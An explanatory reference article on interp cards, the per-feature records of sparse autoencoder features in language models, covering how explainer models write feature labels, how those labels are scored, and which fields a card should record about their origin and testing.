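# Interp cards: recording what a model feature means, and where its automated label came from

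## What is an interp card, and why are most feature labels written by machines?

An interp card records one feature of a language model. A feature is a unit of the model's internal activity that an interpretability tool has isolated. "Interp" is short for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The card holds the feature's identifying number, the evidence about it, a short description, where that description came from, and the results of any checks. Interpretability tools now produce millions of features, so other language models write nearly all of the descriptions. People have compared only a small share of these descriptions with the evidence.

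### From activations to numbered features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Later layers depend on these numbers, but nobody can tell what they represent by looking at them.

Studying one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over its own combination of neurons. If so, researchers should look for those combinations.

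A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for them. It takes the activation vector x from one place in the model, and its encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are vectors of constants, and all four are learned in training. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder adds these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Suppose a toy dictionary has four features and the encoder's sums are 2.1, −0.4, −1.3 and 0.6. After ReLU, only the first and fourth features are active, so the reconstruction is 2.1 times the first direction plus 0.6 times the fourth, plus b_dec.

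Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on activity. In early SAEs, this penalty grew with the sum of the entries of f. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, penalised the number of non-zero entries instead. Some penalty of this kind is necessary because f has far more entries than x. Without one, the autoencoder could rebuild x from a large mixture of entries, none of which need correspond to anything in particular.

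As a result, few features are active at once. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical share below 1% for a given input. The newer SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, have dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million entries, with a target of 10 to 150 active features. In the largest dictionaries, 150 active features is about 0.015% of the total.

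Training compares one vector with another and counts or sums the active entries, so it identifies each feature only by its position in a list, with no description. Bricken and colleagues therefore refer to features by codes such as A/1/2357, meaning model A, training run 1, feature 2357. Lieberum and colleagues call the units an SAE learns "latents" instead of "features", to distinguish them from the concepts that researchers suppose the model represents. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that the match between them is a conjecture.

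### The name as a hypothesis

Naming a feature requires looking at its activating examples, which are pieces of text on which the feature's value is above zero. Kim and colleagues give two simple cases. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to stand for mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to stand for misspellings. The phrase that someone writes down after looking at the examples is the feature's label, which papers also call an explanation, an interpretation or a description.

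A label implies something about text beyond the examples that suggested it. Bricken and colleagues took unusual care to test their hypothesis that feature A/1/3450 stood for Arabic script. They built a separate numerical score for how likely a token was to come from Arabic-script text. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its value exceeded 5. The feature stayed off on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature came on.

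"Arabic script" is therefore a good label for A/1/3450 at high values and a poor one near zero. Few labels can be tested this way. Arabic occupies known blocks of Unicode, so a program can recognise it without human judgment. Bricken and colleagues say they chose such features for being easy to analyse, and that a similar score would be hard to define for text about fantasy games, for example.

For most features, then, labelling means reading examples and judging what the feature means, and a language model now usually does this. An explainer is a language model that writes a label, and a scorer is a language model that tests the label by using it to predict where the feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to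 quickly circle back". The explainer's label was "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", with an added note about return and reversal. The scorer then receives that label and more snippets, and has to pick out the snippets on which the feature is active. This procedure is called automated interpretability, or autointerp.

### Other names for the card

"Interp card" is an informal name, and no published standard appears to define it. The same kind of record has several other names. Kim and colleagues call it a per-feature dashboard, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has an appendix of "Feature Dashboards" that covers individual features by number. interp-lab, a small open-source package for finding and testing features, can produce what its documentation calls a "feature-card report". Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such records for many models, gives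 each feature its own page.

One of those pages is for feature 45380 of an SAE trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The feature's label is "card". Below the label, the page names the labelling recipe and the explainer, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small Google model. The page also lists the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to output next, with " cards" and " card" at the top, which fits the label. The comment section is empty.

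The number on a card matters more than the label for telling features apart, because many features share a label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had annotated by hand and found only 235 distinct labels, with "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 paper on how AI agents choose and use tools, identifies each feature by the model, the SAE and the feature's index within that SAE.

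### Why machines took over the labelling

That hand-annotated set is large for the field but tiny compared with the dictionaries. Kim and colleagues give 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical size of a single SAE, while studies that inspect features by hand usually cover around a hundred. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release and over 30 million features in all, though many of them probably overlap. If a person needed, say, five minutes to examine and label each feature, a dictionary of 16,384 would take about 1,365 hours, and one of 262,144 would take about eleven working years.

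Bricken and colleagues ran into this limit early. They wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment, so one of them scored features and neurons by hand without knowing which were which. He read examples from across each feature's range of values, because a feature can seem to have a clear meaning at its highest values and a less clear one at lower values. He scored 412 intervals of values from 162 features and neurons, while the SAE they were mainly studying had 4,096 features. They called the method "labor intensive", and for anything larger they used Anthropic's model Claude to write and test the labels.

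They took the method from OpenAI researchers who, earlier in 2023, had used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. The method spread quickly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, tabulate sixteen studies by who or what wrote the descriptions. Language models wrote them in fourteen of the studies. The other two relied on people and dealt with circuits, which are small groups of connected components that carry out one task, so there was much less to describe.

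Cost was briefly an obstacle to automated labeling too. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with its own pipeline would cost $1,300 using the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Most of that saving came from the testing. At the prices of the time, writing a million labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $3,400. Testing them the older way, where the scorer predicts a value for every token, cost about $96,000. In EleutherAI's cheaper tests, the scorer made only yes-or-no judgments about whole examples, which cut the testing cost to about $2,540. Later in 2024, Paulo and colleagues, some of them from the same group, put the price of writing a million labels with Llama 3.1 70B at $200. These are old prices for old models, but they made it possible for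 sites to begin offering a label for every feature in a dictionary, when paying people to write them would have been too expensive for anyone.

EleutherAI also compared its explainer models, which labelled 350 features, with a person, who labelled 35. It judged the labels to be similar, which is encouraging, but 35 features from one annotator are limited evidence. It also warned that people do not always write labels with the automated tests in mind, so a label that people find good may need a different test.

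A person who sees no pattern in a feature can leave its label blank, and the dashboards in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* include an interpretive note only where there was one to offer. An automated pipeline normally writes a label regardless, so the presence of a label is weaker evidence that the feature has a clear pattern. Paulo and colleagues expect some features to have no simple description, and they expect the pipeline to give those features labels with poor scores, so a reader who sees only the label won't know that it fits poorly.

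An explainer may also have too few examples to work from. Paulo and colleagues collected activating examples for a dictionary of about 131,000 features from a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active in that sample, so an explainer had no examples from which to label them. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1%. Whether a feature gets a label, and which examples the label is based on, therefore depends partly on which text someone runs through the model.

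Kim and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the process is self-referential when one language model writes the label and another judges it, and that an SAE feature has no correct answer against which to check either model. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, and a scorer's predictions can be checked against whether the feature is actually active on a given text. But the scorer can misread the label, and the choice of test texts can make the label look better than it is. With so little human inspection, these errors may go unnoticed.

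Researchers differ in how much weight they give these labels. *Beyond the Black Box* uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains language models to describe features directly from their decoder directions. It uses Neuronpedia's descriptions as the reference, and a language model judges whether each new description agrees with them. If Neuronpedia's description were wrong, a correct new description would be marked wrong.

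The reader of the page for feature 45380 is in a similar position. They can safely conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the word "card" when prompted with evidence about that feature, but it is unclear what else they know about what the feature means.

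## What does the record of one feature contain?

Neuronpedia's page for feature 4121 is a fairly ordinary interp card. The feature belongs to an SAE for Gemma 2 9B IT, an open Google model in the version tuned to follow instructions. These are the page's main entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
| SAE | 9-gemmascope-res-131k, with 131,072 features |
| Place in the model | output of layer 9 |
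| Index | 4121 |
| Label 1 | By gpt-4o-mini, with the recipe oai_token-act-pair: sections headed "Explanation" or with similar words that signal "clarifications or analyses" |
| Label 2 | By gemini-2.5-flash-lite, with the recipe np_acts-logits-general: "explanation and document structure" |
| Text behind the dashboard | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile |
| Activation density | 0.005% |
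| Most promoted tokens | "Explanation" 2.73, " Explanation" 1.76, "Explicación" 1.15 |
| Most suppressed tokens | " AspNetCore" −0.55, " bookseller" −0.49, "tagHelperRunner" −0.47 |
| Lists and comments | none |

### Identity

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, describes each feature's ID as a combination of the model, the SAE and the index. The ID here is gemma-2-9b-it@9-gemmascope-res-131k:4121. It only identifies which feature the rest of the page is about, and a reader needs all three parts to do that.

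The feature tables in *Beyond the Black Box* show why. Index 10,969 appears twice for Gemma 3 27B, in layer 53 as "password creation, security management" and in layer 40 as "password / account security". Each layer has its own SAE, so these are two different features that share an index and have nearly the same label. Conversely, feature 106,054 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, has two labels, "legal and formal language" in one table and "legal / formal policy language" in another.

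The model's version matters too. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on base models, which have had no instruction tuning. They also released a smaller set for the instruction-tuned 9B model for comparison, and feature 4121 comes from that set.

One technical entry could mislead someone who wants to recompute the feature. The page gives the SAE's architecture as "jumprelu" and its activation function as "relu". A JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE has learned for that feature, and otherwise outputs zero:

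JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In the previous section's toy dictionary, the fourth feature had an encoder sum of 0.6, so ReLU left it active. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 would turn it off. With plain ReLU, feature 4121 would probably be active on more text than it is in the SAE.

### Where the feature is active

Activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature's value is above zero. The dashboard prompts contain about 3.1 million tokens, so if the density comes from those prompts, feature 4121 was active on roughly 157 of them. The SAE's file name includes "average_l0_121", which means about 121 of its 131,072 features are active on a typical token. The average density is therefore 0.09%, about eighteen times that of feature 4121.

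The feature is therefore rare, at least in the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, papers, code and other documents. But Gemma 2 9B IT is a chat model, and chat models often put an "Explanation" heading in their answers, so feature 4121 could well be more common there. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) warn about the same mismatch in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their example texts came from the Pile and Common Crawl and included none of the human–assistant dialogues used to tune Claude, so features specific to such dialogues might not show up clearly.

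Some newer dashboards do use conversations. Neuronpedia's page for one feature of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B draws on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from two chat datasets, about 122 million tokens in all. The page lists the feature's density as 0.000%, but that figure is rounded, so the feature could still be active on up to about 600 of those tokens.

Prompt length also limits what a dashboard can show. The configuration for feature 4121 lists a context size of 1,024 tokens, but the dashboard prompts are only 128 tokens long, too short to show whether a feature depends on something several hundred tokens earlier.

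Activating examples are the most direct evidence for or against a label, because a reader can see what the texts have in common. A saved copy of the page for feature 4121 says "No Known Activations" where the examples should be, which can't be right if the feature's density is above zero. The same words appear in a saved copy of Neuronpedia's page for feature 8125 in layer 41 of the base model, although that feature has a density of 0.453%, or about 14,000 tokens of the dashboard text. The live site probably loads its examples separately, so their absence from a saved copy doesn't show that a feature has none. Readers can check the live page, and programs can request the activations through the public interface described in Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*.

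A card needs the surrounding text of each example as well as the active token. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. They found a feature that is active only on the operator "<=" in the loop of a binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. A list of active tokens would contain only "<=", and a reader could not infer their label, "Binary search loop condition", from that list.

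Even good examples are a selection, usually of the texts with the highest values. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that presented the site as a platform for SAE research, warns that such examples can mislead, which is why the site also lets users test a feature on their own text. For feature 4121, someone could try a heading that reads "Explanation", the same word in mid-sentence, and a passage that explains something without using the word. If the first label is right, the feature should respond to the heading. The label is vaguer about the other two, and the results would help narrow it.

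### What the feature promotes

The promoted and suppressed tokens are evidence about the model's output. They come from the weights of the model and the SAE, so the choice of dashboard text doesn't affect them. A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token before it turns all the scores into probabilities. If d is the feature's direction, meaning its column of W_dec, and u_t is the vector that the model uses to score token t at its final step, then the token's value is roughly

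value(t) = u_t · d

A positive value means that the feature pushes the model towards the token, and a negative value means that it pushes the model away.

The top ten tokens for feature 4121 are all forms or fragments of "explanation", including the Spanish "Explicación" and the Indonesian "Penjelasan". The highest value, 2.73, is for "Explanation" with a capital letter and no space before it, as it would appear at the start of a line. The capitalized form with a space before it has a value of 1.76, and the lower-case form without a space has 1.15. This pattern fits a feature for headings better than one for explanations in general.

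The suppressed tokens have no obvious theme. They include words for a bookseller and a beetroot, as well as several programming terms, all with values between −0.40 and −0.55. I would not draw any conclusions from them.

The calculation leaves out what the layers after layer 9 do to the feature's direction, so it is only a rough guide to the feature's effect. It also doesn't show when the feature is active. A feature that promotes "Explanation" might be active on the heading, just before it, or somewhere else.

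The label and the promoted tokens on a card can differ widely. The label of feature 8125 concerns "specific types of content or categories in text", but its promoted tokens are mostly strings of the letter r. The label may still describe the texts on which the feature is active, but a reader who noticed the mismatch would want to check the examples before using the label.

### Labels and what surrounds them

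Each label on the page for feature 4121 has a line that names the explainer and the labelling recipe, which determines what the explainer sees. According to Neuronpedia, the second label's recipe gives the explainer the top ten promoted tokens along with the activating text. The promoted tokens can't serve as an independent check on that label, "explanation and document structure", because the explainer may have copied a word from the list. The first label's recipe pairs tokens with activation values, so that label's agreement with the promoted tokens is stronger evidence.

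The two labels also differ in meaning, since one covers sections with a particular heading and the other adds document structure in general. Feature 91984 in the same SAE has a similar pair, "JSON object structures" and "user or code snippets". Its top promoted tokens are pieces of JSON punctuation such as ":{", which fit the first label much better. Neuronpedia prints "No Scores" under both of these labels. It also shows no score beside either label for feature 4121, so the page has no test result for them. Feature 8125, by contrast, has an average score of 45 out of 100.

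The page can also list the features whose directions are most similar to feature 4121's. Templeton and colleagues found that such neighbours tend to have related meanings. For example, a "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower features in their largest. Readers can use the list to spot a label that may be too broad, because a neighbour may already cover part of what it describes.

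According to the Neuronpedia guide, users can vote on labels, write their own, leave comments and add features to lists. Feature 4121 has no comments and is in no lists, but somebody may still have examined it. A comment would be useful mainly for its discussion of the evidence.

The fields vary between releases as well. Neuronpedia's page for feature 5426 of an SAE for GPT-2 Small lists the neurons most closely aligned with the feature, which helps a reader tell whether the SAE has merely rediscovered a single neuron. The page for feature 4121 has no such list.

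### How other records divide the same material

Anthropic's displays give more room to examples. Templeton and colleagues identify a feature by its SAE and index, followed by a short name, such as 34M/31164353 "Golden Gate Bridge". They show texts from the top 20 by activation and link to a larger set. They also sampled texts at random from activation bands between zero and the feature's maximum. The weaker examples are useful because a reader of the top 20 alone might never learn that the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

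For the files behind such displays, Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires only an index and examples grouped by activation level. The promoted and suppressed tokens are optional. The label is in a different file, which describes an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another on a single prompt. That file has optional fields for who made the graph, with which software and when, but no field for who wrote the label.

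The sample record in interp-lab's documentation has the same gap. It contains a label, examples, numerical signatures for comparing features, causal effects, and a "source" field. That field is set to "sae", the kind of tool that found the feature, but a reader could mistake it for the origin of the label. However, interp-lab keeps its experiments in separate records. In one sample, switching a feature off lowers the measured behaviour from 0.92 to 0.31. Further records can hold results for randomly chosen control features, which indicate how much of such a drop to expect from switching off any feature.

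*Beyond the Black Box* lists the six stages of its procedure in a table: specify the feature, retrieve its top examples, format them, generate a label, cross-check it and report it. The cross-check compares the label with the same examples the explainer used, so it can catch a label that plainly misdescribes those examples but not one that fits them and fails on others. The table describes the explainer only as a "local or API-based labeling model", so readers can't tell which model wrote a particular label.

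### Why confidence is not a test

Zhuo and colleagues require their explainer, GPT-5.5, to rate its confidence in each label as High, Medium or Low, and allow it to answer "Uninterpretable" instead of writing a label.

A rating of High means that the activating texts and the promoted tokens are coherent, repeated and specific. Medium means that the label is plausible, but the evidence is partial or noisy, or only one of the two sources is clear. Low means that the evidence is weak, sparse or contradictory. An answer of "Uninterpretable" is always rated Low. The explainer's instructions include the statement "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention".

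The explainer bases its confidence rating on the same ten texts it used to write the label, five with the feature's highest values and five chosen at random from the rest. Suppose all ten are about Paris, Rome or Madrid, and the explainer writes "European capitals" with High confidence. If the feature is inactive on Warsaw, Oslo and Athens, the label is too broad, but the rating would still be High because the procedure doesn't test the label on new text.

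A test of a label must be able to produce evidence against it. A scorer's predictions can do this if they are about text the explainer hasn't seen. Ratings could become informative if labels rated High regularly passed such tests more often than those rated Low. Even then, a High rating would only be a reason to expect a label to pass.

"Uninterpretable" means only that this explainer found no pattern in these ten texts and the promoted tokens. Another ten texts might reveal one, so the card should include both the answer and the evidence it was based on.

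### Four things to keep apart

Most of the confusion in these records comes from mixing up observations, claims, origins and tests. An observation is something measured, such as a density or an activating example. A claim is what someone concludes from the observations, usually the label. A claim's origin is who or what made it, and from which evidence. A test compares the claim with observations that could have contradicted it.

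The code-error feature that Templeton and colleagues found has all four. They observed that it was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. They claimed that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though not necessarily all of them. The origin is in the paper's list of contributions, which credits Craig Citro with identifying the feature and leading its exploration. To test its influence, they forced it to a high value on code without bugs, and the model produced an error message that the code would not have caused.

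For feature 4121, the density and the promoted tokens are observations, and the two labels are claims. The line beside each label gives part of its origin. The space for a test is empty. An explainer's confidence rating would go under origin because it is part of what the explainer reported.

The blank card below keeps the four apart. It is this reference's own synthesis of the formats above.

| Part | Field | What to enter |
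|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Model | Name and version, base or tuned |
| | SAE | Release, layer, position and size |
| | Index | The feature's number in that SAE |
| **Observation** | Text searched | Dataset, number of prompts and their length |
| | Density | Share of tokens on which the feature is active, with the number of tokens |
| | Examples | Texts at high, middle and low values, with context |
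| | Near misses | Similar texts on which the feature stays off |
| | Output tokens | Promoted and suppressed tokens, their values and the method |
| **Claim** | Label | The description, or "no pattern found" |
| | Scope | Whether the label concerns the input, the output or both |
| **Origin** | Author | A named person, or the explainer and its version |
| | Evidence seen | The examples, output tokens and prompt given to the author |
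| | Stated confidence | The author's own rating, if any |
| | Date | When the author wrote the label |
| **Test** | Method | What the tester predicted from the label |
| | Tester | A named person, or the scorer and its version |
| | Test material | The texts or interventions, and whether the author had seen them |
| | Result | The outcome, any control and the date |
| | Human verdict | Accepted, rejected or unsure, with the person's name; blank if nobody has looked |

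## How does a language model write a label?

A language model writes a label from a small set of evidence, usually a few dozen short texts on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked. This set leaves out nearly everything else about the feature, so two people who choose the evidence differently can get different labels for the same feature from the same labeling model.

### The first recipe

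In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed the method that later work followed. They labelled single neurons in GPT-2, not SAE features. They gave GPT-4 texts with one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token. GPT-4 replied with a short description, which they tested by having a model predict the neuron's activations from it.

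According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, but just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, got a label that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates.

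The list format probably made the labels worse, because language models learn mostly from running text, which looks very different from a column of word fragments and numbers. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) rewrote the prompt in a more natural format, which improved the labels and greatly reduced the computation needed.

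### The procedure step by step

Paulo and colleagues adopted a similar format for SAE features and released their pipeline as an open-source library called Delphi. It works like this:

1. Run a corpus through the model. They used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training dataset, in passages of 256 tokens.
2. Store each feature's activations. Many features leave little to store: in an SAE with about 131,000 features, 30% of those in a typical layer were active no more than 200 times.
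3. Choose examples. The explainer gets 40 texts of 32 tokens each, and the active token can be anywhere in the text.
4. Mark the active tokens. The text stays whole, with double angle brackets around the active part. In a sample from the prompt, the brackets enclose "over the moon", and a line underneath gives the values: 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon".
5. Prompt the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B. The instructions ask for a short description of what the examples share. They forbid lists of alternatives and let the explainer pass over uninformative examples.
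6. Keep the last line of the reply, which has to begin with a fixed tag, and discard the rest.

Texts of 32 tokens, like short dashboard prompts, can't show that a feature depends on much earlier words. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to handle such features badly, but they accepted this because longer texts would mean either fewer examples or a more expensive explainer.

They then tested different settings on more than 500 features. The table gives the median scores on two tests. In fuzzing, a scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked, and in detection, it judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on both.

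| Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random sample of all examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each activation band | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| No activation values in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Explainer reasons in steps first | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
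| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A person as explainer (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Most of these differences are small. Using a much smaller explainer has the largest effect, lowering the median fuzzing score by about 0.06, and no other change in the table moves either median by more than 0.04. Scores vary far more across features than these medians do across settings. Under the standard settings, the middle half of features scored from 0.67 to 0.86 on fuzzing.

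The advantage of broad sampling depends partly on how labels are tested. Paulo and colleagues drew their test texts evenly from ten activation bands, which favored labels written from a similar mixture. EleutherAI made the same point about its earlier experiments, where matching the texts used to write and test labels was expected to raise scores. Someone who cares only about a feature's strongest activations might reasonably prefer a label written from those.

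### One feature, two labels

A median can hide large changes in individual labels. In an invented example, a feature is active in 1,000 texts. One person gives the explainer the ten texts with the strongest activations. Another sorts the texts by activation into ten bands of 100 and gives the explainer one from each band. Bold type marks the active token, with its activation value in brackets.

| Ten strongest examples | One example from each band, strongest first |
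|---|---|
| the 8.15 to Leeds is running **late** (19.8) | fog **delayed** every flight out of Oslo (17.1) |
| our flight was **delayed** overnight (19.7) | the parcel came a week **late** (13.0) |
| the **delayed** ferry from Calais (19.5) | her rent is **overdue** (10.8) |
| we got into Chicago two hours **late** (19.5) | he handed in the essay **late** (9.1) |
| refunds for **delayed** trains (19.3) | the builders are **behind** schedule (7.4) |
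| the coach was **late** again (19.2) | library books **overdue** since March (5.9) |
| **delays** on the Northern line (19.0) | they **postponed** the vote (4.3) |
| her connection left Madrid **late** (18.8) | we are still **waiting** for the results (2.9) |
| **delayed** departures appear in red (18.7) | payment was due **yesterday** (1.6) |
| the last tram is running **late** (18.6) | a **blue** door at the end of the lane (0.4) |

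A sensible explainer shown the left column would write "late or delayed trains, flights and other transport". One shown the right column would more likely ignore the blue door as noise and write "things happening later than they should", and both labels would fit the evidence they were based on.

Suppose transport accounts for 95 of the texts in the top band, 40 in the next and 5 in each of the other eight. The narrow label then fits 175 of the 1,000 texts and misses 825. If the broad label fits every band except the weakest, it covers 900. But a broader label will also fit more texts on which the feature is off, and neither column includes such texts. The standard packet has only activating examples, so it gives the explainer no evidence about which texts don't activate the feature.

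Paulo and colleagues found that sampling examples from a feature's whole range, instead of using only the strongest, improved the labels of some real features and worsened those of others. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range added zones, cushions, film buffs and the television character Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another, the strongest examples were plainly about food, and the label scored 0.89. The wider sample led the explainer to write a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57. A reader could not have predicted either change from the medians in the table.

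### Labels from what a feature promotes

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides labelling methods into input-based ones, like those above, and output-based ones, which start from a feature's effect on the model's next token. Some features are hard to interpret without looking at that effect. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on assorted function words and punctuation, in which Llama 3 could find no pattern. The tokens the feature promotes include "her", "she" and "herself", and when the prompt included them, Llama 3 revised its label to mention female pronouns.

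*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of collecting this evidence. VocabProj is similar to the calculation behind the promoted tokens on a Neuronpedia page, and it gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts, sets the feature to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. It takes a little more compute than VocabProj, but it includes the effect of the later layers.

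In one comparison of labels, researchers forced features to high values and let the model write. Given only a feature's label, a judge model then had to pick which of three sets of texts the feature had produced, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features from the outputs of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the judge succeeded 49% of the time with labels from activating examples and 56% with VocabProj labels. Labels from activating examples were better at predicting which inputs turn a feature on. Labels that drew on all the evidence did best overall.

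One of their features shows why the combination helps. It is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. A label based on only the sentences or only the promoted words is misleading, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars.

In a manual comparison of 100 features, the input and output labels were similar for 41. The output label was a more general version of the input label for 23, the two made sense as parts of one description for another 23, and they had no clear relation for 13. Every label had already passed a test of its inputs and a test of its outputs, so a label can evidently pass both and still leave out half of what the feature does.

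Output evidence is also available for features with no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the features from layer outputs but only 9% of those from MLPs, the sub-networks inside each layer. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token. Such prompts show that a feature can be active but give little evidence of what it does in ordinary text.

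The method can only describe a feature in terms of tokens, so it describes some features poorly. For example, a feature that tracks position in a text may promote no informative words.

### Labels from the weights alone

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, remove both the corpus and the explainer. They make two lists of tokens for each feature. The output list has the tokens that the feature promotes, calculated much as before. For the input list, let r be the vector of encoder weights for the feature, and e_t the vector with which the model represents token t as input. The token's score is

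input(t) = e_t · r

The tokens with the highest input scores should turn the feature on. For feature 7099 in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens are forms of "your", including Thai and Korean ones. The calculation doesn't require choosing a prompt or a sample, and anyone who repeats it will get the same list.

However, many output lists have no theme. Liu and Deng count a list as coherent if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By that standard, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B have coherent output lists. The exact share depends on their cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer, but this method clearly leaves much of a dictionary without readable labels.

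Whether a feature's lists are coherent also depends on its layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features have coherent output lists, while more than half do in the final layer. Input lists, by contrast, are rarely coherent beyond the first third of the model. A pipeline that uses only one kind of list will therefore label features poorly at one end of such a model.

A coherent list does seem to reflect something real about the feature. Liu and Deng switched off features with coherent lists on texts where they were strongly active and measured the change in the top token's score. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features without coherent lists.

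### Labels from a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a passage of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average of

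‖h − ĥ‖²

Only the text passes between the two models, so it has to carry information about h. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Training keeps it readable by starting both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalising drift. The text can still contain false details. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the passage never mentions, though the general theme is usually right.

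Soon after the release, Lin and Chanin (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Neuronpedia) gave the verbalizer an SAE feature's vector instead of an activation, and it produced passable labels for some features. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and said they had no idea why it sometimes works. Their doubt is reasonable because the verbalizer was trained on whole activations, each a sum of many features' directions, rather than on single directions.

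Verbalizers appeal to Lin and Chanin partly because they need only the vector, while ordinary autointerp involves many "vibes-based" settings, such as the wording of the prompt and the data it includes. But whoever trained the verbalizer also made choices, including the corpus and the summaries it started from, and those are harder for a reader of the label to inspect.

There is some evidence that the descriptions aren't arbitrary. *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* mapped the vectors of 45 features from a Qwen model into the activation space of Gemma 3 27B and gave them to Gemma's verbalizer. The resulting descriptions matched those from Qwen's own verbalizer much more closely than a control with random directions did. This agreement doesn't show that the descriptions are correct, since both verbalizers could be wrong.

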